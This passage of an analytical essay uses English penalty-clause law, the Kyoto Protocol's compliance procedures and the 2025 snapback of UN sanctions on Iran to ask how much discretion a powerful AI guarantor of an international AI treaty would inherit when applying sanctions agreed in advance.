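| Court of Appeal, 2019 | $154,662 | limits everything to $1,038,000 | $1,038,000 |
| Supreme Court, 2021 | $3,459,278.40 | none, because of the exception for negligence | $14,664,035.18 |

If one judge in the majority had voted the other way on "negligence", PTT would have received $1,038,000, about $13.6 million less. Both disputes required substantive judgments, and able judges disagreed about them.

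A better draft would have avoided both problems, with one sentence ending the daily charge on termination and another defining negligence. Neither problem was unusual, because contracts often end early and software projects are often poorly managed. A present-day language model, asked to attack the draft, might well have found them. The case is therefore weak evidence that every list of sanctions must leave something undecided. But the parties had months to negotiate, and apparently nobody noticed the ambiguity about acceptance until the appeal. A guarantor that inherited the contract as signed would have had to choose a reading, and reading it literally would not have settled the matter because the wording supported both sides.

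### When a court refuses to apply the agreed sum

Triple Point also argued that the daily rate was a penalty. According to Howells, it lost this argument at trial and in the Court of Appeal. A ruling in its favour would have overridden the rate the parties had agreed.

The English rule against penalties grew out of a practice common by the sixteenth century. A debtor would sign a bond agreeing to pay a set sum if he failed to do what he had promised, and the sum could be far more than the promise was worth. Courts began to limit the creditor to the actual loss. Later judges asked whether an agreed sum was a genuine estimate of the loss or was meant to frighten the other side into performing.

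In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced that question with a broader one. A clause is now a penalty if it imposes a burden on the party in breach that is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it does not include punishment for its own sake. Courts judge the clause by the circumstances when the parties signed. If it fails the test, it is wholly unenforceable, and the innocent party must prove its loss and claim ordinary damages.

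In the same judgment, the UK Supreme Court decided a second case, *ParkingEye v Beavis*, about parking at a retail park in Chelmsford. Signs there set a two-hour limit and a charge of £85 for breaking the rules. Mr Beavis stayed for two hours and 56 minutes, ignored the demand for payment and later argued that the £85 was a penalty. The court upheld the charge by six votes to one, although it was not an estimate of anyone's loss, because the landowner had an interest in freeing spaces for other shoppers and ParkingEye, which managed the car park, had an interest in income to run the scheme. The judges also thought the amount reasonable compared with charges at other car parks.

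Lord Toulson dissented on the basis of separate regulations on unfair consumer terms. He thought ParkingEye had to show that a motorist would have agreed to the charge in an individual negotiation on equal terms, and had not shown it. Consumer law gave the judges another ground for overriding the charge, and they disagreed about that too.

The test leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever applies it, because it doesn't fix how large a charge must be before it is out of all proportion. If ParkingEye had charged £850 instead of £85, a judge would probably have struck it down, but honest judges would disagree about some of the charges in between.

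### Whether a clause is a sanction at all

The penalty rule applies only to secondary obligations, which arise when somebody breaks a promise, and not to primary obligations, which are the promises themselves. Judges may therefore review the agreed sanction for breaking a bargain but not the fairness of the bargain itself.

Suppose a supplier promises to deliver an oven by 1 March and to pay £5,000 if it fails. The payment is a secondary obligation, and a court can ask whether it is excessive. Suppose instead that the supplier makes no promise to deliver, but the contract requires it to pay £5,000 if no oven has arrived by 1 March. The payment is then a conditional primary obligation, and the penalty rule does not apply. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption admitted in their joint judgment that this distinction can have capricious results, but they thought it helped that courts look at the substance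 of a term and ignore its label.

Mr Makdessi's case shows how much can depend on the distinction. He and a partner sold a controlling stake in the largest advertising group in the Middle East to Cavendish, part of the WPP group, and promised not to compete with the business. If either broke that promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and Cavendish could buy his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill, the value of the firm's reputation and relationships. Mr Makdessi admitted he had continued to help a competitor. The clause on instalments alone could cost him up to $44,181,600, whereas he had settled the advertising company's own claim against him for $500,000.

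His lawyer objected that the share clause punished small breaches most, because the less a seller harmed the goodwill, the more of it he had left to lose. The Court of Appeal struck down both clauses as penalties. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption restored them because they considered them primary obligations. In their view, the sellers earned the full price partly by staying loyal, so a disloyal seller had not earned all of it. They added that they had no legal standard for judging how much less Cavendish would have paid for a business whose founder might be disloyal. The parties had bargained for months as equals, with expert lawyers, and were better placed to judge.

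Other judges have found the line hard to draw. In a 1989 case, a shipowners' insurance club could cancel a member's cover retrospectively if the member failed to pay a contribution. Two appeal judges thought the penalty rule might apply, while the third thought the term was just an ordinary condition of being insured. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption suspected that the third judge was right. The Supreme Court still did not fully agree in 2015. Lord Hodge held that the penalty rule can cover clauses that withhold a payment after a breach, while Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption only assumed that it can.

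The High Court of Australia extended the rule against penalties in 2012, in a case about bank charges for bounced cheques. It held that the rule could apply even when the customer had not broken the contract. The UK Supreme Court declined to follow, partly because commercial contracts often make payments depend on events, and judges would then have to review many of those payments for fairness.

A treaty drafter could exploit the English distinction. The treaty could let each state run 75 per cent of its AI chips, and the rest only while it has a clean record, instead of taking away 25 per cent for a deliberate breach of a training cap. A state that deliberately breached the cap would lose the same chips on the same day under either wording. A guarantor with power to review sanctions but not entitlements would have to decide whether the clause was really a sanction or an entitlement.

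### What happens to an excessive sum elsewhere

Most Western legal systems limit agreed penalties. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US case law, an agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the loss the parties expected or the loss that occurred, and of how hard the loss is to prove. American courts can therefore take some account of what happened after signing. They also measure the sum mainly against loss, which probably leaves less room for the wider interests that justified the £85 charge.

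Under the French Civil Code, judges may reduce an agreed sum that is manifestly excessive or raise one that is derisory, and the parties cannot contract out of this power. Suppose the restaurant's supplier owed £50,000 for each day an oven was late, so that eight days of delay came to £400,000, but the restaurant lost only £3,000. An English court that found the clause to be a penalty would award the £3,000, but a French judge could award £10,000 or £50,000, because the Code doesn't specify how far to reduce the sum.

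Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption rejected the idea that English courts should reduce a penalty, because the courts would then be writing a new contract for the parties. But striking out a clause works only if something else can take its place. They noticed this problem in Mr Makdessi's case, where the law would have had no other formula for the price of his shares if the court had struck out the one in the contract.

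### Whether an enforcer should have this power

The first argument for enforcing whatever the parties agreed is certainty. A remedy agreed in advance is much less useful if the party in breach can always ask a judge to set it aside. The parties may also have accepted a harsh sanction in exchange for something else, such as a better price, in which case removing the sanction gives one side a benefit it didn't bargain for. Cavendish's barrister asked the court to abolish the penalty rule. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption doubted that judges would invent the rule today, but they declined to abolish it.

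They gave several reasons for keeping it. Statutes protect consumers but not the many small businesses and professionals who are just as vulnerable. The rule also fits with other limits that courts place on remedies, such as generally refusing to order someone to perform a contract if damages would do just as well. A further reason applies with some force to states. If a sanction pays the victim of a breach far more than the victim loses, the victim may hope for a breach or even provoke one.

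A guarantor that enforced everything would have less to decide, because it would not have to weigh anyone's interests and a state could not talk it out of a sanction. But it would also enforce mistakes and terms that a stronger state had imposed on a weaker one. When parties bargain as equals with good advice, English judges presume that they know their own interests best. Many states negotiating with the United States or China would not meet those conditions.

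A guarantor that applied the English test would have to take a position on the purpose of the treaty. Suppose it had to switch off all of a state's AI chips after a third grave and deliberate breach of a training cap, and the state protested that its hospitals depended on them. Whether the sanction was disproportionate would depend on how dangerous the breach was. Someone who thinks an unauthorised training run could lead to human extinction would find almost no sanction excessive, while someone who thinks the danger is remote might find this one absurd. If the guarantor struck out the sanction, there would be no ordinary damages to replace it, so the guarantor would have to invent a substitute or let the breach go unpunished.

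The parties could make this choice themselves by forbidding the guarantor to refuse any listed sanction, setting a numerical ceiling that it must apply, keeping the power of mercy for their own vote, or letting the victim choose between remedies. A ban on override is easier to write than a complete list of sanctions, because one rule covers every entry. It would remove a significant part of the guarantor's discretion, provided the guarantor did not recover it through interpretation. English judges once used interpretation in a similar way. Lord Leggatt recalled in the UK Supreme Court that, before Parliament gave judges power over unreasonable exclusion clauses in 1977, they used artificial rules of interpretation to get around such clauses.

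## The Kyoto Protocol's fixed consequences for missing a climate target

States came closest to choosing their sanctions in advance under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. It limited the greenhouse gases that most industrialised countries could emit between 2008 and 2012. Each country's limit, its "assigned amount", was set in tonnes, and a country that expected to exceed it could buy spare tonnes from others. Negotiators also specified the consequences for a country that exceeded its limit anyway, and set up a committee to apply them.

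### A consequence for each failure

The list of consequences is in UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). The UNFCCC is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, Kyoto's parent treaty, and one secretariat serves both. The committee has two branches. The facilitative branch offers advice, helps to arrange money or technology, and chooses among these measures as it sees fit. The enforcement branch consists of ten elected members with legal experience, who do not represent their governments. It must apply this list:

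| Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Emissions above the assigned amount | a declaration of non-compliance; a deduction of 1.3 times the excess from the next period's amount; a plan for meeting the next target; no selling of tonnes until the branch allows it |
| Faulty measurement or reporting | a declaration of non-compliance; a plan to put things right within a year |
| Failure to meet the conditions for using the trading mechanisms | suspension from those mechanisms |

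Suppose a country may emit 1,000 million tonnes in the first period and emits 1,100 million. Once experts have reviewed its figures for the final year, it has another hundred days to meet its limit by buying 100 million spare tonnes. If it buys none, the branch deducts 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the second period, 100 million to make up for the excess and 30 million as a penalty. For a country that makes its cuts five years late, the penalty works like interest of about 5.4 per cent a year.

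The enforcement branch cannot lower the factor of 1.3 because a cold winter increased emissions, or raise it because the government never tried to meet its target. Once the branch's members agree on the size of the excess, the factor determines the deduction.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, instead lets the parties choose their response to a breach case by case at their meetings. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* contains an "indicative list" of three measures they might take when a country is in breach: offering assistance, issuing a caution, or suspending some of the country's rights and privileges under the treaty, such as those on trade or funding. The list doesn't match measures to kinds of breach, so one country might receive a grant and another lose trading rights for the same failure. Case-by-case choice is common in environmental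 treaties, where meetings of the parties make the final decision on most breaches, according to *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy*.

Under Kyoto, the parties' meeting has a much smaller role. It hears an appeal only from a country that says the branch denied it due process in a decision about its emissions target. Overriding the branch takes three-quarters of the votes, and even then the case goes back to the branch, so the meeting never picks a sanction itself. Kyoto's negotiators thus let neither the enforcers nor the politicians set the size of the main sanction. The MIRI draft on superintelligence is much closer to the Montreal Protocol because its list of responses is open.

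### Twelve cases in twenty years

The UNFCCC lists twelve cases that have come before the enforcement branch. They involve eleven countries, with Ukraine appearing twice. The branch resolved its last open question in September 2025, and the Compliance Committee has no further meetings planned, according to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025).

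Many of these cases were about measurement and reporting. Greece lost access to the trading mechanisms in April 2008 because the branch found problems with its system for measuring emissions, including doubts about whether its staff were competent. Greece sent revised reports and plans and regained access that November, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The list set suspension as the consequence, but the branch had to decide whether the Greek system was good enough and later whether it had improved enough, so it also determined how long the suspension lasted.

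The UNFCCC's list of cases does not record how often countries disputed the consequence itself. In Croatia's case, which lasted more than two years, the argument was about whether there had been a breach.

### Croatia and the power stations it no longer had

Croatia had to keep its emissions 5 per cent below their level in 1990, its base year. In 1990 it was still part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power stations in the other republics. Emissions from those plants did not count as Croatia's, so its base-year figure was low, between 31 and 32 million tonnes. In 2006 the parties to the UNFCCC allowed it to add 3.5 million tonnes to that figure. Croatia ratified Kyoto the next year and calculated its assigned amount from the higher figure.

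The experts who reviewed this calculation objected that the permission applied to Croatia's duties under the parent treaty, not to its Kyoto target. Over five years, at 95 per cent of the base year, the addition was worth about 16.6 million tonnes, or 11 per cent of the 148.8 million tonnes that the experts thought Croatia should have.

UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) sets out both sides' arguments. The enforcement branch relied on the ordinary meaning of Kyoto's text, which let countries moving to a market economy choose a base year other than 1990 but did not let them add tonnes to their base-year emissions. It also held that a decision by the parties to the UNFCCC did not bind the parties to Kyoto, even though every party to Kyoto also belonged to the UNFCCC.

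Croatia replied that Kyoto existed to carry out its parent treaty, the UNFCCC, so the branch should read it in light of that treaty's purpose. No other base year would help, because the power stations had never been on Croatian soil. Croatia argued that without the addition, its allowance would suit the electricity demand of 1974. It also pointed out that in 1998, after Kyoto's adoption, the UNFCCC parties let Slovenia, another former Yugoslav republic, use 1986 as its base year. According to Croatia, nobody asked Kyoto's own parties to confirm this. The branch answered that Slovenia's permission had not added tonnes to its base-year emissions, and that the branch had no mandate to consider whether the review process treated countries equally.

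In November 2009 nine members voted against Croatia and one abstained. The lack of dissent suggests that the branch had the better reading of the text. But a lawyer could reasonably have preferred Croatia's reading, since the UNFCCC's parties had adopted the permission without a vote against it, and Croatia said it had joined Kyoto on that understanding. The branch therefore made a substantive judgment, and 16.6 million tonnes depended on it. Croatia also complained that someone who worked on the preliminary finding had belonged to the European Union's 2006 delegation, which had expressed a reservation about using the permission under Kyoto. An AI guarantor would never have served on a delegation, but the parties might still distrust whoever trained it.

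Once the branch had found a breach, the list determined the consequences. The branch declared Croatia in non-compliance, required a plan within three months and suspended it from the trading mechanisms. In its appeal, Croatia asked the parties to confirm the extra 3.5 million tonnes or to overturn the finding. It did not argue that suspension was too harsh or that another sanction would be fairer.

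The parties did not finish considering the appeal at their 2010 meeting, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. Croatia accepted the experts' figure that December, and the branch restored its access on 8 February 2012, as UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012) records. The fixed list worked much as its drafters probably hoped, since nobody spent those two years bargaining over the penalty. But it did not make the case less contentious, because the amount Croatia could emit depended on how the branch read the treaty.

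### What the list left to the branch

For faulty reporting, the branch must take into account the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of the failure. This leaves some room for judgment, but the branch must still issue the declaration and require the plan, so the four considerations probably affect mainly what it expects the plan to contain. The instruction does not apply to the deduction for excess emissions. One option in a UNFCCC negotiating text from 2000 would have made the same considerations a general principle, alongside a principle of "automaticity". It is hard to see how an enforcer could have fully followed both.

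The branch has more freedom elsewhere. It can drop a question it considers trivial, or refer a case to the facilitative branch "where appropriate", which could mean advice instead of a sanction. After a country exceeds its target, the branch also decides when that country may sell tonnes again. It must lift the ban unless it finds that the country has not shown that it will meet its next target. Judging this requires forecasting a whole economy's emissions several years ahead, and competent forecasters could easily disagree. A superintelligent guarantor would presumably forecast better, but it would still need to know how sure to be before lifting the ban, and the procedures give no figure.

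In a case about Liechtenstein, the branch resolved a problem that the list did not anticipate. At the end of each period, a country has to "retire" enough tonnes to cover its emissions, which means permanently removing them from circulation. The branch considered whether Liechtenstein had complied with its target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020 (UNFCCC, 2024). Liechtenstein had more than the 1,558,777 tonnes it needed in its registry but had not retired enough of them by the deadline, according to the branch's UNFCCC decision. The branch later allowed it to retire them after the deadline "on an exceptional basis", according to a further UNFCCC decision.

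This was probably a sensible result, since Liechtenstein held enough units to cover its emissions and the atmosphere was no worse off. However, the procedures do not mention retirement, so the branch had to work out how to correct the failure. If it had instead treated the full amount as excess emissions and applied the factor of 1.3, the deduction would have been about 2.03 million tonnes, taken from Liechtenstein's allowance for a third period. But the procedures fix the factor only for deductions from the second period and require an amendment to set a later rate. The parties also never agreed a third period, so there was no allowance to deduct from.

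### Avoiding the deduction

The same weakness existed from the start, because the main sanction was a deduction from an allowance that the parties had not yet negotiated. Suppose the country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes would otherwise have accepted 950 million for the second period. The deduction of 130 million should leave it with 820 million. But if it holds out for 1,080 million and the others give way, the branch can apply the deduction exactly as written and the country will still have 950 million.

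Other governments might recognize this tactic, but they could not easily prove it, since a country can always find reasons why its next target should be generous. They might also accept a generous target to keep the country in the treaty. The parties did negotiate the second-period targets, and a UNFCCC decision shows that at their 2012 meeting in Doha they agreed that countries would revisit their targets by 2014 and could tighten them.

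A country could also refuse a second target. Canada, Japan and Russia said in 2010 that they would not accept new Kyoto commitments, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). The deduction would not affect a country without a second allowance, though the branch could still declare it in breach and stop it from selling tonnes.

Canada went further and left the protocol. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country was "invoking our legal right to formally withdraw". He argued that the treaty would not work because it did not commit the United States or China to any cuts, according to IISD (2011), a think tank that follows environmental negotiations. Kent also said that staying would force Canada to spend about $14 billion on credits from abroad, according to a newspaper report reposted by SEJ (2011), an association of environmental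 journalists. That sum was the cost of buying enough spare tonnes to meet the target, not a fine.

Under Article 27, quoted in *Why Canada should not withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol* (Bankes, 2011), a party may leave at any time after its first three years, and its withdrawal takes effect one year after it gives notice. Canada's withdrawal therefore took effect in mid-December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended. The enforcement branch could find that a party had exceeded its emissions limit only after the period was over and experts had reviewed the final year, so Canada left before the fixed consequences could be applied to it. The withdrawal also left it unclear what duties Canada still had for the years in which it had been a party. UNFCCC (2014) set out issues for the branch to consider about how withdrawal affected Canada's duty to report its emissions.

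### What a powerful guarantor could change

The enforcement branch could not make a country cut its emissions. Its main sanction was an entry in a set of accounts, which mattered only if the country accepted another target and then met it. The sanction may not even have been binding, because Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for binding consequences, and the parties adopted the list of sanctions by an ordinary decision and put off the question of an amendment. A guarantor that could seize money or switch off computer chips would not depend on such cooperation, and a treaty that clearly bound its parties would remove the legal doubt.

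The treaty gave every party the right to withdraw, so even a strong guarantor would have had to override it to keep Canada in or hold it to its target after it left. The parties could instead make a departing country liable for any excess emissions up to the day it leaves, and a strong guarantor could then enforce that. They would also need a rule for calculating the excess partway through a period, since Kyoto's limits applied to total emissions over five years.

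The guarantor's power alone would not stop a country from offsetting the deduction by negotiating a larger allowance for the next period. To detect this, the guarantor would have to estimate what allowance the parties would have agreed if there had been no breach. If it then rejected the allowance they did agree, it would be setting climate policy. The parties could avoid the problem by fixing the later allowances before the first period began, but they would be committing themselves long before they knew what cuts would cost. Or they could choose a sanction that does not depend on a later negotiation, as the Security Council did when it provided for its earlier sanctions on Iran to return automatically.

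Perfect measurements of every power station in the former Yugoslavia would not have resolved Croatia's dispute either, because the guarantor would still have had to decide whether a permission under one treaty counted under the other. Kyoto's parties could have settled that with one sentence, and the enforcement branch twice suggested that Croatia ask them to consider its circumstances.

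## The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran

Kyoto's main sanction depended on an allowance that the country in breach would later help to negotiate. The UN Security Council avoided that weakness in 2015, when it backed a deal on Iran's nuclear programme. The sanctions for a breach already existed in full, and the drafters arranged the voting so that Iran's allies could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism ten years later. They say it worked as written, while Russia and China say it never took effect.

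The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear activities in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran made the deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions.

### A veto that works in reverse

Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a new sanction, so Russia or China could normally have protected Iran after a breach. Resolution 2231 reverses the vote through a mechanism that diplomats call the "snapback". The text, which the United Nations published in *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out these steps:

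1. A "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

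A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. A permanent member that complains can therefore veto the draft, and the sanctions return even if the other fourteen members support it. The Council may also "decide otherwise", but that would take another resolution, which the same member could also veto.

To trigger the return of sanctions, the accusing state has to believe that there is a serious breach but does not have to prove it to anyone. This was meant to spare the Council the kind of argument that Croatia had with Kyoto's enforcement branch. There is only one penalty, so Iran would face the same sanctions for exceeding a limit slightly as for exceeding it fortyfold. Iran had warned that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so other states had little reason to use the snapback over a small breach.

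The accusing state also largely decides whether Iran is spared. If it tells the Council within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.

Even the content of the sanctions was somewhat uncertain. Suppose a German firm signed a contract in 2023 to sell Iran equipment that the deal allowed but the old sanctions had banned. Under paragraph 14, the returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to earlier contracts, provided those contracts are consistent with the deal, with Resolution 2231 and with "the previous resolutions". If the last condition means full compliance with the old sanctions, the exemption protects only contracts that those sanctions would have allowed anyway. If it requires less than that, the firm may keep its sale.

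### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions on Iran. On 20 August 2020 it nevertheless notified the Council that Iran was in breach and said the 30 days had begun.

The American ambassador, Kelly Craft, defended this in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and paragraph 11 gives the right of notification to any participant that is a state. Craft pointed out that the Council could easily have limited this right to states "currently" participating. The Council had evidently thought about who should have the right, since the word "State" excludes the European Union. She also argued that the deal was a political arrangement with no legal force, so leaving it could not change the text of a Council resolution.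 In her view, her opponents were adding "silent conditions" to that text.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote to its president to oppose the American move, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The president, Indonesia's ambassador, said that he could take no further action without consensus. Niger, which held the presidency the next month, took the same position, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020). Britain, France and Germany called the American notification "incapable of having legal effect" in a joint statement published by the UK government. Josep Borrell, who coordinated the Joint Commission of the deal's participants, said in *Statement by European Union High Representative Josep Borrell* (2020) that the United States could not count as a participant state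 because it had ended its participation by presidential memorandum and had taken no part in the deal's activities since.

On Craft's reading, the sanctions would return after 30 days anyway, because the Council had not voted to keep them lifted. Most other members acted as if there had been no notification. A lawyer could defend either view of the word "participant". The list might record which states held the right permanently, or it might be shorthand for the states in the deal, on the assumption that they would stay in it. The choice between these readings determined whether Iran faced UN sanctions from September 2020, so it was a substantive judgment.

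The presidency's reason is also hard to reconcile with the mechanism. If a notification counted only when the Council agreed it was valid, Iran's allies could stop any snapback by disagreeing. The president's task was formally clerical, but the president first had to decide whether there was a valid notification.

### The sanctions return in 2025

The right to use the snapback was due to expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. By then Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for years. It began reducing its compliance in May 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and international inspectors then lost track of the country's enriched uranium.

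On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany (the E3) notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. The letter from the E3 (2025) specified that each country was acting individually as a participant state, presumably so that a flaw in one country's standing would not affect the others. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). They also cited advanced centrifuges, enrichment at prohibited sites and cuts to monitoring.

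The E3 had offered in July to postpone the deadline, and they kept the offer open during the 30 days. In return, Iran had to restore inspectors' access, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States. Resolution 2231 did not require those talks, but the E3 could ask for them because they alone could call off the snapback, so a sanction fixed in advance still gave them something to bargain with.

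Iran then agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, on how to resume cooperation. Russia thought the agreement was serious progress towards the E3's conditions. The E3 thought it was not enough, apparently because it contained no firm deadlines. The E3's view prevailed because the resolution gave nobody else the power to declare the issue resolved.

South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the required draft even though Russia and China rejected the notification. On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of passing, so its opponents did not need a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension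 of the deal and lost by the same margin. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

According to the E3, the six resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. The measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles, among other things, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

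The returned sanctions have no end date. If nobody had used the snapback, the remaining restrictions would have ended three weeks later. Lifting the sanctions would now take a new Council resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

### What each side says the trigger requires

Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* reports that Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, argued that the mechanism required only a notification by a participant state. The wording supports her, since paragraph 11 mentions only the notification and what the notifying state believes. It also begins with "Decides", the word the Council uses for binding measures, while paragraph 10 "encourages" participants to settle complaints through the deal's own dispute procedure. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025), the E3 also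 say that they did trigger this procedure, in January 2020, and that the deal's coordinator acknowledged it.

Russia argued the opposing case in a legal note its diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy circulated with *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). Russia treats the deal and the resolution as a single document because the Council endorsed the deal and attached it to the resolution. Under the deal, a complaint goes first to the Joint Commission and may then go to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board. The complaining state can go to the Council only if it is still dissatisfied. According to a later statement Polyanskiy sent with *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), the Joint Commission never met to consider the European complaint of January 2020.

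Russia also objected that the E3 had broken the deal themselves. They kept sanctions that they were due to lift on 18 October 2023, imposed new ones and went along with American pressure on Iran. The note relies on the principle of good faith, under which a party cannot claim rights under an agreement while failing to perform its own duties, and cites the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. Iran also complained about the vote itself. The Council had said in paragraph 11 that it intended to take account of the views of the states involved, and the Iranian Foreign Ministry accused the president of ignoring them in its *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

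On the dispute procedure, the E3 probably have the better argument. Russia says in its note that the procedure has "serious procedural gaps". Nobody had specified how to start it, when its time limits begin or which days count towards them, and Russia says the participants must fix these gaps by consensus before anyone can use the procedure. If so, Iran or Russia could have blocked every complaint by withholding agreement, which would defeat a mechanism designed to work over their objections. Still, it would be odd for negotiators to set up several stages of review if an accuser could skip them.

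It is harder to say whether the accuser must have complied with the deal. Paragraph 11 does not mention the accuser's conduct, but enforcers often read agreements against unwritten background rules, as Lady Arden did in the Triple Point case. Requiring compliance would stop a state that regretted the deal from breaking its own promises and then using the snapback to end it. But it would also give an accused state a defence in many cases, since most participants in a long and bitter agreement will have fallen short somewhere.

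To apply the condition, an enforcer would also have to decide whose breach came first and whether it excused the next one. Iran exceeded the limits years before the E3 kept their sanctions in 2023, so the E3 could present their conduct as a response. Russia says Iran's conduct was a lawful response to the American withdrawal in 2018 and to Europe's failure to make up for it. International law has general rules on countermeasures, but an enforcer would still have to judge this history to apply them. The snapback's drafters avoided a ruling on whether Iran was in breach by asking only what the accuser believed. A condition about the accuser's own compliance would make that ruling necessary again, because Iran's conduct would help to determine whether the E3's was justified.

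The E3 could reject the American notification in 2020 and send their own in 2025 without contradicting themselves, because they had never left the deal. Russia was consistent too. In 2020 its ambassador said that only a participant in the deal could trigger the snapback, according to the US Institute of Peace (USIP), and in 2025 it again denied that the accusers were entitled to do so. The possible readings of the trigger lead to these results:

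| What the trigger requires | US notification, 2020 | E3 notification, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The state is on the list in paragraph 10 | valid | valid |
| The state is also still in the deal | invalid | valid |
| The state has also completed the dispute procedure | probably invalid | disputed |
| The state has also kept the deal itself | invalid | invalid, if Russia is right about 2023 |

Since the sanctions return in full or not at all, the choice of reading decides the whole outcome.

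### Sanctions without monitors

The disagreement has made enforcement uneven. The old resolutions provided for a sanctions committee of Council members and a panel of independent experts to report violations. Most members say both came back with the sanctions, but Russia and China say neither exists. The committee had held no meetings by June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It had not approved eight proposed experts or an American update to the list of sanctioned people and companies, apparently because Russia and China objected. It did let through thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. Each time, Russia and China wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

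On 17 September 2026, nine days before the panel's mandate was due to end, the United States asked the Council to extend it for another year. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Losing the mandate changed little in practice, because the panel had had no members the whole year. Nichols explained in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) that appointing them required consensus.

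The American representative accused Russia and China of hiding their own dealings with Iran. Russia replied that the sanctions panel had no legal basis because the sanctions had not returned. France said the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged the snapback, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The panel's supporters may set up a monitoring team outside the Council, as they did after Russia ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024.

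The sanctions stayed in force despite the veto. Resolution 2231 had protected their return from a veto, but it also restored the old monitoring system with its weaknesses. A permanent monitoring body, with appointments that no single country could block, would have made the mechanism much stronger.

### What a guarantor would inherit

A powerful AI guarantor could solve most of these enforcement problems. It could freeze accounts and stop arms shipments without waiting for a committee to choose a chair. It might also locate the uranium that inspectors have been unable to verify since June 2025, including an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Russian and Chinese firms could not ignore the sanctions just because their governments did not recognise them.

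But the guarantor would first have to decide whether there were any sanctions to enforce. Governments now act on their own readings. Britain says that every UN member must apply the arms embargo (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026), while Russia and China consider themselves free to disregard it. As a result, the sanctions only partly affect Iran. A guarantor would have to impose one reading on everyone, so its decision would matter more than any government's does now. If it accepted the notification, Iran would face the full sanctions. If it required accusers to have kept the deal, and agreed with Russia that the E3 had not, Iran would face none. Waiting for the parties to agree would also favour Iran, which would escape the sanctions in the meantime.

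Better information would not settle this dispute. The parties mostly agree on who sent the notification and which sanctions the E3 kept in 2023. A guarantor might establish exactly what happened to the January 2020 complaint, but it would still have to decide whether that was enough and whether it mattered.

The parties could settle much of this beforehand. They could agree that a notification from any listed state is enough, whatever that state has done and whether or not it used the dispute procedure. The guarantor would then need to check little more than a name and a date. Under that rule, the American notification of 2020 would have restored the sanctions against the wishes of thirteen of the Council's fifteen members. The parties could add that a state loses the right to notify once it announces its withdrawal in writing. That would have blocked the American notification and left the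 E3 free to act in 2025, without any inquiry into who had broken the deal first.

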